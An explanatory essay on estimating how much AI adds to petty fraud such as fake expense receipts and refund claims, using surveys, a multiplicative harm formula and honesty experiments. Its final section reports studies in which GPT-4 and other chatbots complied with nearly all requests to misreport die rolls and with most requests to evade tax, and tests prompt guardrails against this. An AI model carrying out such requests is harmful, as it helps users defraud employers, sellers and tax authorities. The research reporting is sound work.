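# Measuring how much AI adds to casual misuse by ordinary users

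## What casual misuse is and what uplift means

Casual misuse of AI is a small, opportunistic deception by an ordinary person who uses a widely available AI tool, with no special skill and little planning. In a typical case, an employee claims for a business lunch that never took place by asking a chatbot to draw a restaurant receipt with a given date and a few dishes, then attaching the image to an expense claim. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS) gives the imaginary lunch as an example in an article on forged financial documents. The article appeared a week after OpenAI's release, on 25 March 2025, of an image generator that could produce realistic pictures with legible text. On 3 April, Daily Dot's *‘The era of fraud is here’* (2025) described a post on X with a chatbot-generated steakhouse bill that included itemised dishes, tax, a tip and a total of $277.

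The same kind of act is possible wherever someone gives money or credit based on a picture or a piece of text. A shopper who wants a refund sends the seller a fake photo of mould on fresh food or a crack in an intact screen. Both examples come from *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with merchants and platform staff about such claims. A policyholder adds a dent to a picture of a car before filing an insurance claim. A student hands in coursework that a chatbot wrote, and someone paid small sums to fill in online questionnaires lets a chatbot invent the answers. In these last two cases nobody forges a document, and the loss is hard to price because the damage is to the worth of a grade or a data set. They belong with the others because the person still passes off a machine's output as something else for a small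 gain.

### Where casual misuse stops

Casual misuse differs from expert attacks and organised fraud in skill, planning, the number of people involved and the loss per act. An expert attack, such as breaking into a company's payment system, takes training that most people lack. Organised fraud may need little technical skill, but it takes several people planning together, and its victims usually lose far more than victims of casual misuse.

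ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how much larger investigated fraud is than casual misuse. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, collected 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $55,000 where one person acted alone and $324,000 where three or more worked together. Expense schemes appeared in 13% of the cases, with a median loss of $36,000 and a median duration of 18 months. By comparison, an AI-made receipt claims roughly $100 on average, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026). The association's figures lean towards serious fraud by design. According to The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it’s AI vs AI* (2025), it asks each member for the largest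 case they have recently investigated, so an employee who claims for one made-up lunch will almost never appear in the data.

Repetition blurs the line between petty and serious fraud, because many small fakes can add up to a large loss. The expense schemes in the ACFE data cost employers a median of $1,900 a month, which is equal to 19 fake receipts of $100 each. Anant Kale, chief executive of the expense-auditing company AppZen, says in the article in The Star that employees commonly make their first fake to cover a real expense, perhaps because they lost the receipt, and do it again when nobody catches them. AppZen once found a batch of AI-made hotel and airfare receipts from an employee who claimed for a trip to Bangkok but had never been there.

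Organised rings use the same tricks. Zhang and colleagues argue that generative AI is turning refund fraud from isolated opportunistic acts into organised operations, and note that "refund-fraud-as-a-service" software circulates on messaging platforms. The buyer of such software may be as unskilled as the employee with the lunch receipt, but the seller is plainly running a business. The study's 29 interviewees can describe what organised claims look like to those who receive them. They cannot say what share of all false claims comes from rings rather than from shoppers acting on a whim, and that share matters a good deal to an estimate of casual misuse.

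### Harm compared with a world without AI

Uplift is the harm that occurs with AI available minus the harm that would have occurred without it, so evidence that people misuse AI is not enough to show uplift. The harm with AI is hard to observe, and the harm without it cannot be observed directly because AI is already available. Any estimate therefore needs a substitute for present conditions without AI, such as an earlier year, a group of people without access, or people's own accounts of what they would otherwise have done.

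Research on the release of AI models uses a similar idea called marginal risk. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) looked at several kinds of misuse of openly released models, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that existing research could not adequately establish how much risk the models added beyond that of older technology. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) defines marginal risk as the added risk beyond both existing technology and models already on the market. That baseline suits a company deciding whether to release one more model, but it would greatly underestimate what AI as a whole adds to petty fraud. If a dozen chatbots can already draw a receipt, a thirteenth changes almost nothing, even though the dozen together may have changed a great deal.

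Part of what looks like uplift is substitution, the use of AI for a deception the person would have carried out anyway by another method. Other methods were easy enough to find. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) describes templates from disreputable websites as the usual source of fake receipts before AI, and PYMNTS also mentions photo editing. A count of AI-made fakes doesn't show how many people switched tools and how many would otherwise have stayed honest. AppZen's finding that AI now accounts for about 71% of the fake receipts it catches (Treasury News Network, *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, 2026) is therefore compatible with a large uplift or with hardly any.

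Suppose a company used to receive 100 fake receipts a year, all made from templates. It now receives 110, of which 77 are made with chatbots and 33 from templates. AI's share of the fakes is 70%, but the number of fakes has grown by only 10%. If nothing else changed, 67 of the chatbot receipts replaced template receipts and the other ten are additional.

Even the ten would not be enough to measure uplift, because substitution can also do harm. Someone whose clumsy template an auditor would have spotted may now get paid by using AI instead, and that loss counts as uplift even though the number of attempts is the same. Other fakes cost nobody anything. Expert Insights' *Workers Scam Employers With AI-Generated Expense Receipts* reports AppZen's observation that some employees are only recreating a receipt they lost, for money they really spent.

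The case for expecting some uplift beyond substitution is that forgery has become much easier. The UTS article uses the fraud triangle, a classic model in which fraud requires an incentive, a rationalisation and an opportunity. Lack of technical skill used to limit the opportunity, and AI removes that limit. Mason Wilder, research director of the fraud examiners' association, told the Financial Times, as quoted by Expert Insights, that there is now "zero barrier for entry", whereas five years ago a forger might have needed some skill with Photoshop. If the model is right, and AI leaves incentives and rationalisations roughly unchanged, the new fraudsters are people who already had both and lacked only the opportunity. Surveys from before AI give a first idea of how many such people there are.

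### Petty fraud before AI

Small-scale cheating was common long before chatbots. *Law-abiding majority* (Karstedt and Farrall, 2007) reports a 2002 survey of 1,807 people aged 25 to 65 in England and Wales about what it calls the crimes of everyday life, which it describes as individually small and collectively very damaging. At some time, 61% had committed at least one offence on a list that included paying cash in hand to avoid tax and keeping the money when a cashier gave too much change. About 7% had padded an insurance claim, and 5% had claimed a refund they knew they were not entitled to. By 2006, selling essays to students was also a million-pound business in Britain.

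More people in the same survey were willing to cheat than had done so. While 22% would consider padding an insurance claim, three times the share who had done it, one in ten would consider making a false refund claim. This gap is the closest the older data comes to counting the people an easier method might tempt. It is a rough guide, because the survey doesn't show whether they held back for lack of a good forgery or for another reason, such as never having had a claim to pad.

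For a baseline that runs into the AI years, the best source is Cifas' *Fraud Behaviours Survey 2025*. Cifas, a British fraud prevention service, puts a set of scenarios each year to about 2,000 adults and asks about first-party fraud, in which someone knowingly misrepresents their identity or gives false information for gain. The share who said they had done this themselves went as follows:

| Year of survey | Admitted first-party fraud |
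|---|---|
| 2021 | 8% |
| 2022 | 9% |
| 2023 | 11% |
| 2024 | 10% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 are each one percentage point lower than those in Cifas' *1 in 8 UK adults admit to committing fraud* (2023), which also specified that the question covered the previous 12 months. With either set of figures, the share rose before chatbots could generate a passable image of a receipt, and it had returned to its starting level in the year they became able to do so. A 2019 Cifas survey found that one in seven adults had committed some form of consumer fraud, according to The Independent's *One in seven British adults admit to committing fraud*.

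The flat line is evidence against a large surge in petty fraud generally, but much weaker evidence about the kinds of fraud that AI makes easier. With 2,000 respondents, chance alone can move the result by nearly two percentage points from one year to the next, and a true rise of one point, which the survey could easily miss, would mean roughly half a million more people. The most common frauds in the survey also need no forgery, so an image generator would be of little use in committing them. In 2025, 18% said that they or someone they knew had falsely reported a parcel as undelivered, and 16% said the same about falsely claiming the council tax discount for people who live alone.

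Baselines for expense fraud come mostly from companies that sell software to stop it, which have an interest in high numbers. Emburse's *Nearly One in Four Employees Have Used Expense Fraud* (2024) reported that 24% of 1,021 full-time employees, most of them managers, admitted to passing off personal purchases as business expenses. The polling company YouGov ran the survey in January 2024, over a year before the image generator that made fake receipts easy. In 2026 Emburse put the figure for employees in the United States at 27%. This three-point rise is small compared with the spread of AI-made receipts, but it doesn't show that most of those receipts are substitution. The question was about personal purchases, which come with genuine receipts, rather than purchases that never happened. NSAcoop's *Expense Fraud Estimated to Cost $1.9B Annually* (2018) reported an estimate by Chrome River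 Technologies, another seller of expense software, that travel expense fraud cost American organisations $1.9 billion a year.

### What needs measuring

The total harm from casual misuse depends on how many people try it, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does. AI could change any of these, and it could raise some while lowering others.

The number of people who try depends on participation, the share of people with the opportunity who attempt the deception at least once in a period. The Cifas percentages come close to measuring this, although they count all adults, including those who had no opportunity. Participation is easy to confuse with prevalence, the true share of people, claims or documents in a population that are fraudulent. The Association of British Insurers was estimating prevalence among claims when it said that 4% of household insurance claims in 2000 were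 fraudulent, a figure Karstedt and Farrall cite. An employee who forges ten receipts in a year adds one person to the count for participation and ten receipts to the count for prevalence, so converting one figure into the other requires knowing how often the same people repeat the act.

Opinions differ on whether AI makes success more likely. *Expenses fraud* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), warns that AI-made claims are slipping through checking systems. But it also quotes ICAEW's head of data analytics, Ian Pay, who finds AI-made receipts fairly easy to spot and has yet to see one that would fool him. His experience is some evidence, but he wouldn't know about any receipts that had fooled him, because he would have taken them for genuine.

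The cost per act may even have fallen. PYMNTS gives an average of $182 for the older template fakes and about $100 for those made with AI, and suggests that people keep their claims under the limits for automatic approval. The harm to others also goes beyond the money paid out. Merchants who spoke to Zhang and colleagues now ask for videos from several angles before they grant a refund, which inconveniences honest customers too. Even a total for the harm would not measure uplift. Cifas' *Fraud acceptance hits tipping point* (2026) carries a University of Portsmouth estimate that refund fraud costs British online retailers up to £5.76 billion a year, but that amount includes every customer who would have cheated without AI.

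No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theory can show how the quantities combine, but not how large they are. Surveys cover participation best because they can pick up acts that nobody caught, provided people answer honestly about their own dishonesty. Experiments can give AI to one group and withhold it from another, which lets researchers compare results with and without it, though usually with small stakes and an artificial task. Evidence on success and cost comes mainly from the records of employers, shops and insurers, who know what they caught but have to guess how much they paid out on attempts they missed. AI companies can see a request for a fake receipt but seldom what the user did with it. Case reports establish that a trick works and that people pass it on, but not how many others tried it. Safety tests can show how readily a model makes the fake receipt when asked, although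 their designers have mostly had more capable attackers in mind.

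## How to add up many small harms

The yearly harm from one kind of casual misuse, such as fake expense receipts, is the product of five quantities:

harm = people with the opportunity × participation × attempts per person × success rate × loss per success

Uplift is this product with AI minus the same product without it. An attempt is one false claim, and it succeeds if somebody pays out on it. Risk analysts use similar formulas for much larger harms. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt works and the damage when it does. The paper estimates each factor first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then again with AI, and treats the difference as the added risk. It keeps the number of attackers separate from attempts per attacker because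 AI could increase the incentive to attack and let each attacker work faster. For casual misuse, it helps to split the number of attackers into the number of people with the opportunity and the share who take it, since AI hardly changes how many employees file expense claims.

### An invented example

The table uses invented figures for 10 million employees who can file expense claims. The first column describes a year without AI. In the second, AI leads more people to make fakes, lets each of them make more, and makes the fakes more convincing. The third shows pure substitution, where the same people make as many fakes as they would without AI, but the fakes are more convincing.

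| | Without AI | AI adds people and fakes | Pure substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 1% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Fakes per participant | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Success rate | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Loss per success | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Fakes submitted | 200,000 | 450,000 | 200,000 |
| Fakes that fail | 80,000 | 135,000 | 60,000 |
| Total loss | $12 million | $31.5 million | $14 million |
| Uplift | | $19.5 million | $2 million |

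Chatbots could account for 70% of the fakes that auditors catch in both cases, even though the uplift is nearly ten times larger in one than in the other, so the flagged share doesn't distinguish them. Counting the fakes that auditors catch would help, but it can also mislead. Under pure substitution, the count falls from 80,000 to 60,000, assuming that auditors catch every fake that fails, while the loss rises by $2 million.

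Dividing the $19.5 million among its causes takes care because the factors multiply. Raising participation alone would add $6 million, raising attempts alone would also add $6 million, and raising the success rate alone would add $2 million. These amounts total $14 million. The other $5.5 million arises because the new participants also make more fakes, and better ones. Logarithms make it possible to divide the growth among the factors by turning their product into a sum. The total loss grows by a factor of 2.625, which is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.167, and the natural logarithms of those three numbers (0.41, 0.41 and 0.15) add up to the logarithm of 2.625 (0.97). Participation and attempts therefore account for about 42% of the growth each, and the success rate for 16%.

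This split is only a convention, and it doesn't measure how much an employer would save by reversing one of the changes. Bringing participation back to 1% would cut the loss from $31.5 million to $21 million. That saving of $10.5 million is larger than participation's 42% share of the uplift, which is $8.2 million.

Real cases may not have one dominant factor either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method of Murray and colleagues to nine kinds of cyberattack. In its tentative estimates, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contribute to the uplift, and none dominates. Cyberattacks are very different from faked lunch receipts, but the result is a reason not to assume in advance that AI acts mainly by improving the quality of fakes.

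Several of the factors are hard to measure. In the example, the half-percentage-point rise in participation matters a great deal, but a survey the size of Cifas's could easily miss it.

Attempts per person also pose a problem because a few people make most of them. The National Academies' *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) describes cases in which people forged $20 notes on ink-jet printers. The average case involved 13 notes, but the forger passed only one note in 23 cases and only two in 18, and one case involved 432. If the busiest forgers are also the most skilful, multiplying the average number of attempts by the average person's success rate gives too low a total. Suppose 90 employees make one fake each with a 50% chance of success, and ten make 21 each with a 90% chance per fake. The average employee makes three fakes and has a 54% success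 rate, which suggests 162 successes among the 100 employees, but the true number is 234. The formula works only if the success rate is averaged over fakes (78% here), not over people.

Calculating the success rate requires a count of the fakes that nobody noticed. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) modelled the flow of forged notes from printing to circulation. The council had figures for the notes that the Secret Service seized but not for the fraction of attempts to pass a note that succeeded, and it suggested controlled experiments to measure that fraction.

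### Why more people might try

The formula doesn't explain why AI should change participation. The standard economic account is from Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. On this account, a person commits an offence if they expect more utility from it than from other uses of their time and resources. The expected utility of the offence is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where p is the chance of conviction, U the person's utility function, Y the gain and f the punishment in money terms. Offenders may have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

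The effort of forging can be counted as the value of the time it takes. Suppose an employee who weighs only average outcomes could gain $100 from a fake receipt, with a 5% risk of a punishment as bad as losing $1,000. The expected punishment is equivalent to losing $50, so the fake is worth $50 before counting effort. If making it takes three hours in a photo editor and the employee values an hour at $20, the effort comes to $60 and the fake isn't worth making. A chatbot that does the job in five minutes reduces the effort to less than $2, which makes the fake worthwhile even though the gain, risk and punishment haven't changed.

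A fall in effort alone should therefore raise participation. It should also raise attempts, because each further fake takes less effort, and lower the average claim. At $60 of effort, this employee would bother only with claims above $110, but with the chatbot any claim above about $52 is worth faking. This may be another reason, besides the limits for automatic approval, why the AI-made receipts in PYMNTS's figures are for smaller amounts than the older template fakes.

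Becker's model predicts the direction of these changes but not their size, which depends on how many people were refraining because of the effort involved. Someone who refrains out of conscience won't respond to a faster tool. Becker puts willingness to break the law into a catch-all variable along with legal income, so the model allows for moral reluctance to cheat but doesn't assign it a value. AI may also change how risky people think cheating is. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in which crime usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment. If the same holds for padded claims, a belief that AI fakes are hard to spot could matter as much as the time saved, and the two effects would be hard to separate in data on how many people take part.

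A small obstacle can have a large effect on opportunistic crime. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, studied West Germany, which began fining motorcyclists without helmets in 1980. Anyone who wanted to steal a motorcycle on impulse now had to have a helmet with them or risk attracting the police. Motorcycle thefts fell by more than 60%, and Mayhew and colleagues found no increase in thefts of cars or bicycles afterwards. This counts against the idea that people who want to cheat will always find another way, and so against the assumption that most AI fakes simply replace fakes people would have made by other means. The evidence is indirect, because the fines raised the risk of stealing a motorcycle as well as the effort, and people who give up when an obstacle appears may not come back in equal numbers when one disappears.

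### Comparing petty fraud with rare attacks

Expected loss puts petty fraud and expert attacks on the same scale. For an attack, it is the yearly chance of the event multiplied by the damage. The uplift of $19.5 million in the invented example equals a new 1% chance each year of an attack that causes $1.95 billion in damage. If AI caused both increases, an assessment that covered only the attack would miss half of the added expected loss.

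Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, find it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because that treats a likely small loss the same as an unlikely large one. They define risk instead as the full set of things that can happen, with the likelihood and damage of each. The FAIR Institute's *How Expected Loss Can Be a Misleading Estimate of Risk* gives an example. A 1-in-10 yearly chance of $4,000 of damage to a house and a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of a car crash that costs $8 million both average $400 a year, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them.

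The average doesn't show how much the loss varies from year to year. If the 450,000 fakes succeed or fail independently, chance typically moves their yearly total by only about $30,000. The attack costs nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1.95 billion in the other. In practice, the fakes are not independent, because a better image generator or a new detector changes the odds for all of them at once. Even so, a detector that halved their success rate would lower the yearly total by less than 1% of the $1.95 billion.

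Steady losses are also easier to measure than rare attacks. Petty fraud produces data every year, so a bad estimate of it should be noticed fairly soon. Most years have no attack, so estimates of how likely one is still depend largely on judgement.

Some losses also can't be reversed. An employer can recover or absorb a false payment, but nothing makes up for deaths in a biological attack. This is one reason for legal thresholds that single out catastrophic harm. Expected loss also doesn't show who pays. Spread evenly over 10 million employees, the uplift in the example would be $1.95 each, which few employers would notice, but actual losses are uneven. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) points out that counterfeiting costs the American economy very little in total, but that whoever is holding a fake note when it is recognised, usually a shop or another service business,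 loses its whole value.

Officials dealing with counterfeiting have also had to weigh petty offenders against very capable ones. *Is That Real?* reports that in fiscal year 2005, hobbyists and petty criminals with ordinary printers and copiers accounted for $31.3 million of the $56.2 million in fake notes passed in the United States, while state-sponsored counterfeiters accounted for $1.4 million. The National Research Council still describes the state-sponsored group as a strategic concern, partly because a hostile government may want to damage confidence in the dollar. That judgement is reasonable, but it would have been a poor reason to ignore the petty offenders, who did most of the measurable damage.

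### Costs beyond the money taken

A successful fake moves $100 from one party to another, so it is debatable how much of that sum is a loss to society. Becker argues that the amount stolen is still a fair first approximation of the loss, because if theft is a competitive trade, thieves will put in time, equipment and risk worth roughly as much as they steal. The argument is weaker for a fake receipt that takes five minutes to make, because the forger puts in so little that more of the $100 is a pure transfer. The loss to society then lies mainly in what other people spend or give up because fakes exist.

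Those costs can be much larger than the sums taken. A 2012 study of cybercrime led by the University of Cambridge found that protection can cost far more than the threat. Cambridge's slides on the study separate the criminals' revenue from the victims' direct losses, the cost of defence and indirect losses such as reduced confidence in online banking. Spam is an extreme case. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. In an earlier version of the paper, Reiley and Rao put the loss to society at $100 for every dollar of a spammer's profit, three times the ratio for car theft. The ratio for spam shouldn't be applied to fake receipts, because a spam message takes nothing from most of the people who get it, while a fake receipt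 takes $100 when it works.

The invented example gives an idea of what checking could cost. Suppose each of the 10 million employees files 20 honest claims a year, and employers introduce a check that costs ten cents per claim. The check wrongly flags one honest claim in a thousand, and each false alarm takes up $25 of somebody's time. Employers would then spend $25 million a year, $20 million on checking and $5 million on false alarms. If the check cuts the success rate of the fakes from 70% to 35%, it saves $15.75 million, which is less than it costs. If it also brings participation and attempts back to their levels before AI, it saves $24.5 million and employers roughly break even. They would still query or refuse 200,000 honest claims a year.

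Some businesses protect themselves by turning honest customers away. The National Research Council, citing the Bank of Canada, reports that when fake Canadian $100 notes reached 300 per million, up to 11% of merchants stopped accepting $100 notes, even genuine ones.

### Evidence that loses its value

A photo of a broken screen persuades a seller partly because faking one used to take some work. Economists call such evidence a costly signal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured what happened to one such signal, the written job proposal, when AI made it easy to produce. Workers on Freelancer.com apply for small jobs with a price and a short proposal. The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job, and click records to estimate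 how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, it was worth only $14.85. Employers had good reason to care less about the score. In the earlier period, higher-scoring proposals tended to have taken more time, and workers who spent more time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In 2024 the score no longer predicted the rating, and among proposals from the site's own AI writing tool, the ones that took less time scored higher. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. This fits the prediction that people make more attempts when each takes less effort, though the rise may also have other causes.

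To isolate the effect of the lost signal, Galdin and Silbert simulated the pre-ChatGPT market without written proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total surplus, the combined gain to workers and employers, fell by only 1%. Workers lost 4% of their surplus, but employers ended up slightly better off because they paid lower wages. A small total loss can thus include a large loss to the people the signal used to help. The real effect by 2024 was probably smaller than in the simulation, because the signal's measured value fell by 42% rather than disappearing. Using the site's tool is not fraud, but the study is relevant because fake photos weaken the signal from honest photos in the same way.

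Two other studies also found that AI improves the letters of weaker applicants most, but they differ on whether this leads to more replies or interviews. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that workers with access to the Freelancer.com tool were more likely to hear back from employers. *Labor market signals* (2026) found better cover letters but no increase in interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. The results may differ because the Freelancer.com tool tailored each letter to the job, which is what employers on the site had been paying for. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people, but this helps an honest applicant only if the recruiter can tell who wrote the letter.

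The formula for harm does not include the declining value of photos and receipts as evidence. This is a diffuse risk whose effects cascade over time, and Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for such risks. This loss needs a separate estimate, for example a comparison of how often photos of damage showed real damage before and after image generators became common.

### Whether early losses last

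Institutions adapt, so losses in the first year or two may overstate the lasting ones. Employers on Freelancer.com, for example, began giving less weight to proposals within months of ChatGPT's release. Before the release, a proposal that scored three points higher on the 18-point scale had a 30% to 40% better chance of winning the job. According to Galdin and Silbert, this advantage began to shrink soon after the release and fell to about 10% once the site introduced its own writing tool in April 2023. Giving proposals less weight protected employers, but it shifted part of the harm to able workers who wrote good ones.

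Forged banknotes provide a longer record. Digital equipment produced less than 1% of the counterfeits found in the United States in 1995 and 54% in 2005. Arrests over notes from ink-jet and laser printers rose from 37 in 1995 to 4,500 in 2000, according to *Counterfeit Currency, Technology and the Manufacture*, an encyclopedia entry. The total value of fakes passed in the country grew far less than extrapolating from these figures would have suggested. It stayed at roughly $40 million to $50 million a year, according to the National Research Council, although 2005 itself was somewhat higher. A *Deterrence Fact Sheet* from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints the notes, credits public education, law enforcement and the redesign of the currency in the late 1990s. Growth after 2005 was also modest. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014)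 puts the fakes recovered in one year at $88.7 million, compared with $70.9 million passed or seized in 2005.

This is good evidence that the flagged share can rise steeply without a steep rise in losses, but it doesn't show that home printers added nothing. Between 1995 and 2005, seizures of counterfeit dollars abroad fell from $350 million to $20 million as the Secret Service helped close large printing operations. Without home printers, the domestic total might have fallen too. That total also excludes what the government spent on new designs and shops spent on checking notes.

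Forecasts of receipt fraud depend heavily on how fast employers adapt. If the uplift in the invented example starts at $19.5 million and halves each year as employers improve their checks, it comes to about $38 million over five years. Extrapolating from the first year gives $97.5 million. An early estimate could also be too low, because a trick that few people know about in its first year may be common by its third. The checks described above would also cost $25 million a year, or $125 million over the five years, which is more than the extra fraud would have cost if employers had done nothing and it had stayed at its first-year level.

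## Experiments on whether AI makes people cheat more

In Becker's model, AI leads more people to cheat because it saves them effort. AI could also reduce the discomfort people feel when they see themselves as dishonest or look dishonest to others, and experiments can test this directly. People may feel less of this discomfort when they leave the dishonest step to a machine or deal with a machine instead of a person.

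### The die-roll task

Most of the experiments use a simple game. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the result and earns money according to the report, for example $1 for a one and $6 for a six. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied. But honest reports from a large group should average 3.5, so a clearly higher average means that some people cheated. Other versions use coin tosses, where honest participants should report a win about half the time.

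*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind and concluded that people lie surprisingly little. The 44,390 participants, from 47 countries, took on average only about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying, which corresponds to an average report of about 4.1 on a six-sided die. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) put the average for die-roll tasks at 4.24 and estimated that at most 52% of participants lied.

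The 52% estimate comes from the share of people who report a one, the lowest roll, since nobody gains by falsely claiming it. About 17% of participants should roll a one, so if only 8% report it, roughly half of those who rolled it must have lied. People who rolled a one had the most to gain from lying, so the estimate is an upper limit for everyone else. Many liars evidently exaggerate a little instead of claiming a six. Gerlach and colleagues found signs that journals favour striking results, and correcting for this lowers the die-roll average somewhat.

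*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) cites studies in which cheating in such games correlated with fare dodging, absence from work, misconduct at school, breaches of prison rules and the adulteration of milk. These correlations suggest that people who cheat in the game are also more likely to break rules in daily life. But the rate of cheating in the game can't be taken as the rate outside the laboratory. If half the players lie, it doesn't follow that half of all employees forge receipts.

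Abeler and colleagues also tested why people lie less than they could. Only two of the many explanations they compared fitted all the data, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. In one of their own experiments, a computer made the random draw, so the researchers could later check who had lied. Participants exaggerated less than when the draw was private.

### Letting a machine report

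Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested what happens when a machine makes the report. In their first study, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and could earn one cent per point, or 60 cents at most. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others left all ten reports to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

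- Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as reporting a five whenever the die showed a two.
- Some trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six.
- Some set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

A second study of 801 people let those in the machine groups choose whether to use the program. About half did so, whichever way of instructing it they had. The results for those who used it were close to those of the first study:

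| Who reported the rolls | Honest, both studies | 95% interval, study 1 | 95% interval, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| A machine, by the participant's rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| A machine, from examples the participant chose | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| A machine, with a goal set on a dial | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. A person who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that they never asked for a lie, unlike someone who writes "report five when the die shows two". The drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules surprised the researchers. It suggests that delegating the act makes cheating easier even when there is little ambiguity, although some participants may have made mistakes with an unfamiliar method.

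The 15% figure uses a broad definition of cheating, which counted any dial position short of full accuracy. If the positions were evenly spaced, one notch was worth only about four cents over the ten rolls. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared how large the reported numbers were, so they don't depend entirely on this definition.

The comparison group was also unusually honest, probably because the researchers could see the rolls. Only 5% of that group cheated, so the 85% who cheated with a machine is 17 times as many. At most 52% of people lie when they roll in private, and 85% is less than twice that upper limit. The size of the machine effect therefore depends heavily on how many people would have cheated without one.

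One experiment suggests that people don't always behave more selfishly when a machine acts for them. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues had groups of six contribute money towards a shared target, with a 90% risk of losing what they had left if they missed it. Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played the game themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when they picked a program to play for them and seven of eight when they customised one. The experiment had few groups, and it measured cooperation rather than honesty.

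### Asking in plain language

People usually instruct a chatbot in words. In the third study by Köbis and colleagues, 390 participants wrote short instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot, and also reported die rolls themselves. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, the same share as with explicit rules. The study found no clear evidence that participants asked the chatbot to cheat more than the human agent (p = 0.12).

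Independent raters, who didn't know which agent each instruction was for, also found no such difference. They judged 40% of the instructions dishonest, which was more than the writers themselves did, and the excess consisted of requests for partial cheating. Some people may have hinted at what they wanted without admitting it, even to themselves.

The responses of human and AI agents differed far more than the requests they were given. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them up to 50 cents for doing what the writer wanted. When told to cheat as much as possible, about half still refused, while GPT-4 nearly always complied. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for machines and vice versa. In a further test with 55 requests for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied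 79% of the time.

The researchers then tried to stop the models from cheating by adding a sentence, known as a guardrail, to the prompt. One version was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another was a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest was an outright ban on misreporting. They put each version either in the system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 became mostly honest with all six combinations. The three newer models mostly went on cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's message. Since a user who wants to cheat would not add that ban, a company would have to append it automatically, with a separate ban for every kind of fraud it could think of.

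The fourth study used a tax return instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. The analysis covers 695 people, after the researchers removed likely bots and instructions that made no sense. This time, people wanted machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. They intended a chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. On $100 of income, the chatbot would hide about $17 and the human agent $15.

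The models carried out about 60% of the requests to evade tax by declaring nothing, compared with about 95% of the requests for full cheating with dice. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of such requests across the two studies. Guardrails generally reduced tax evasion too, but the task-specific reminder in the system prompt did not.

### How far the results have aged

All four models are old by the standards of December 2026. Their developers released them between June 2023 and December 2024, and the guardrail tests on dice took place in January 2025. There seems to be no direct replication with 2026 models. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less honest.

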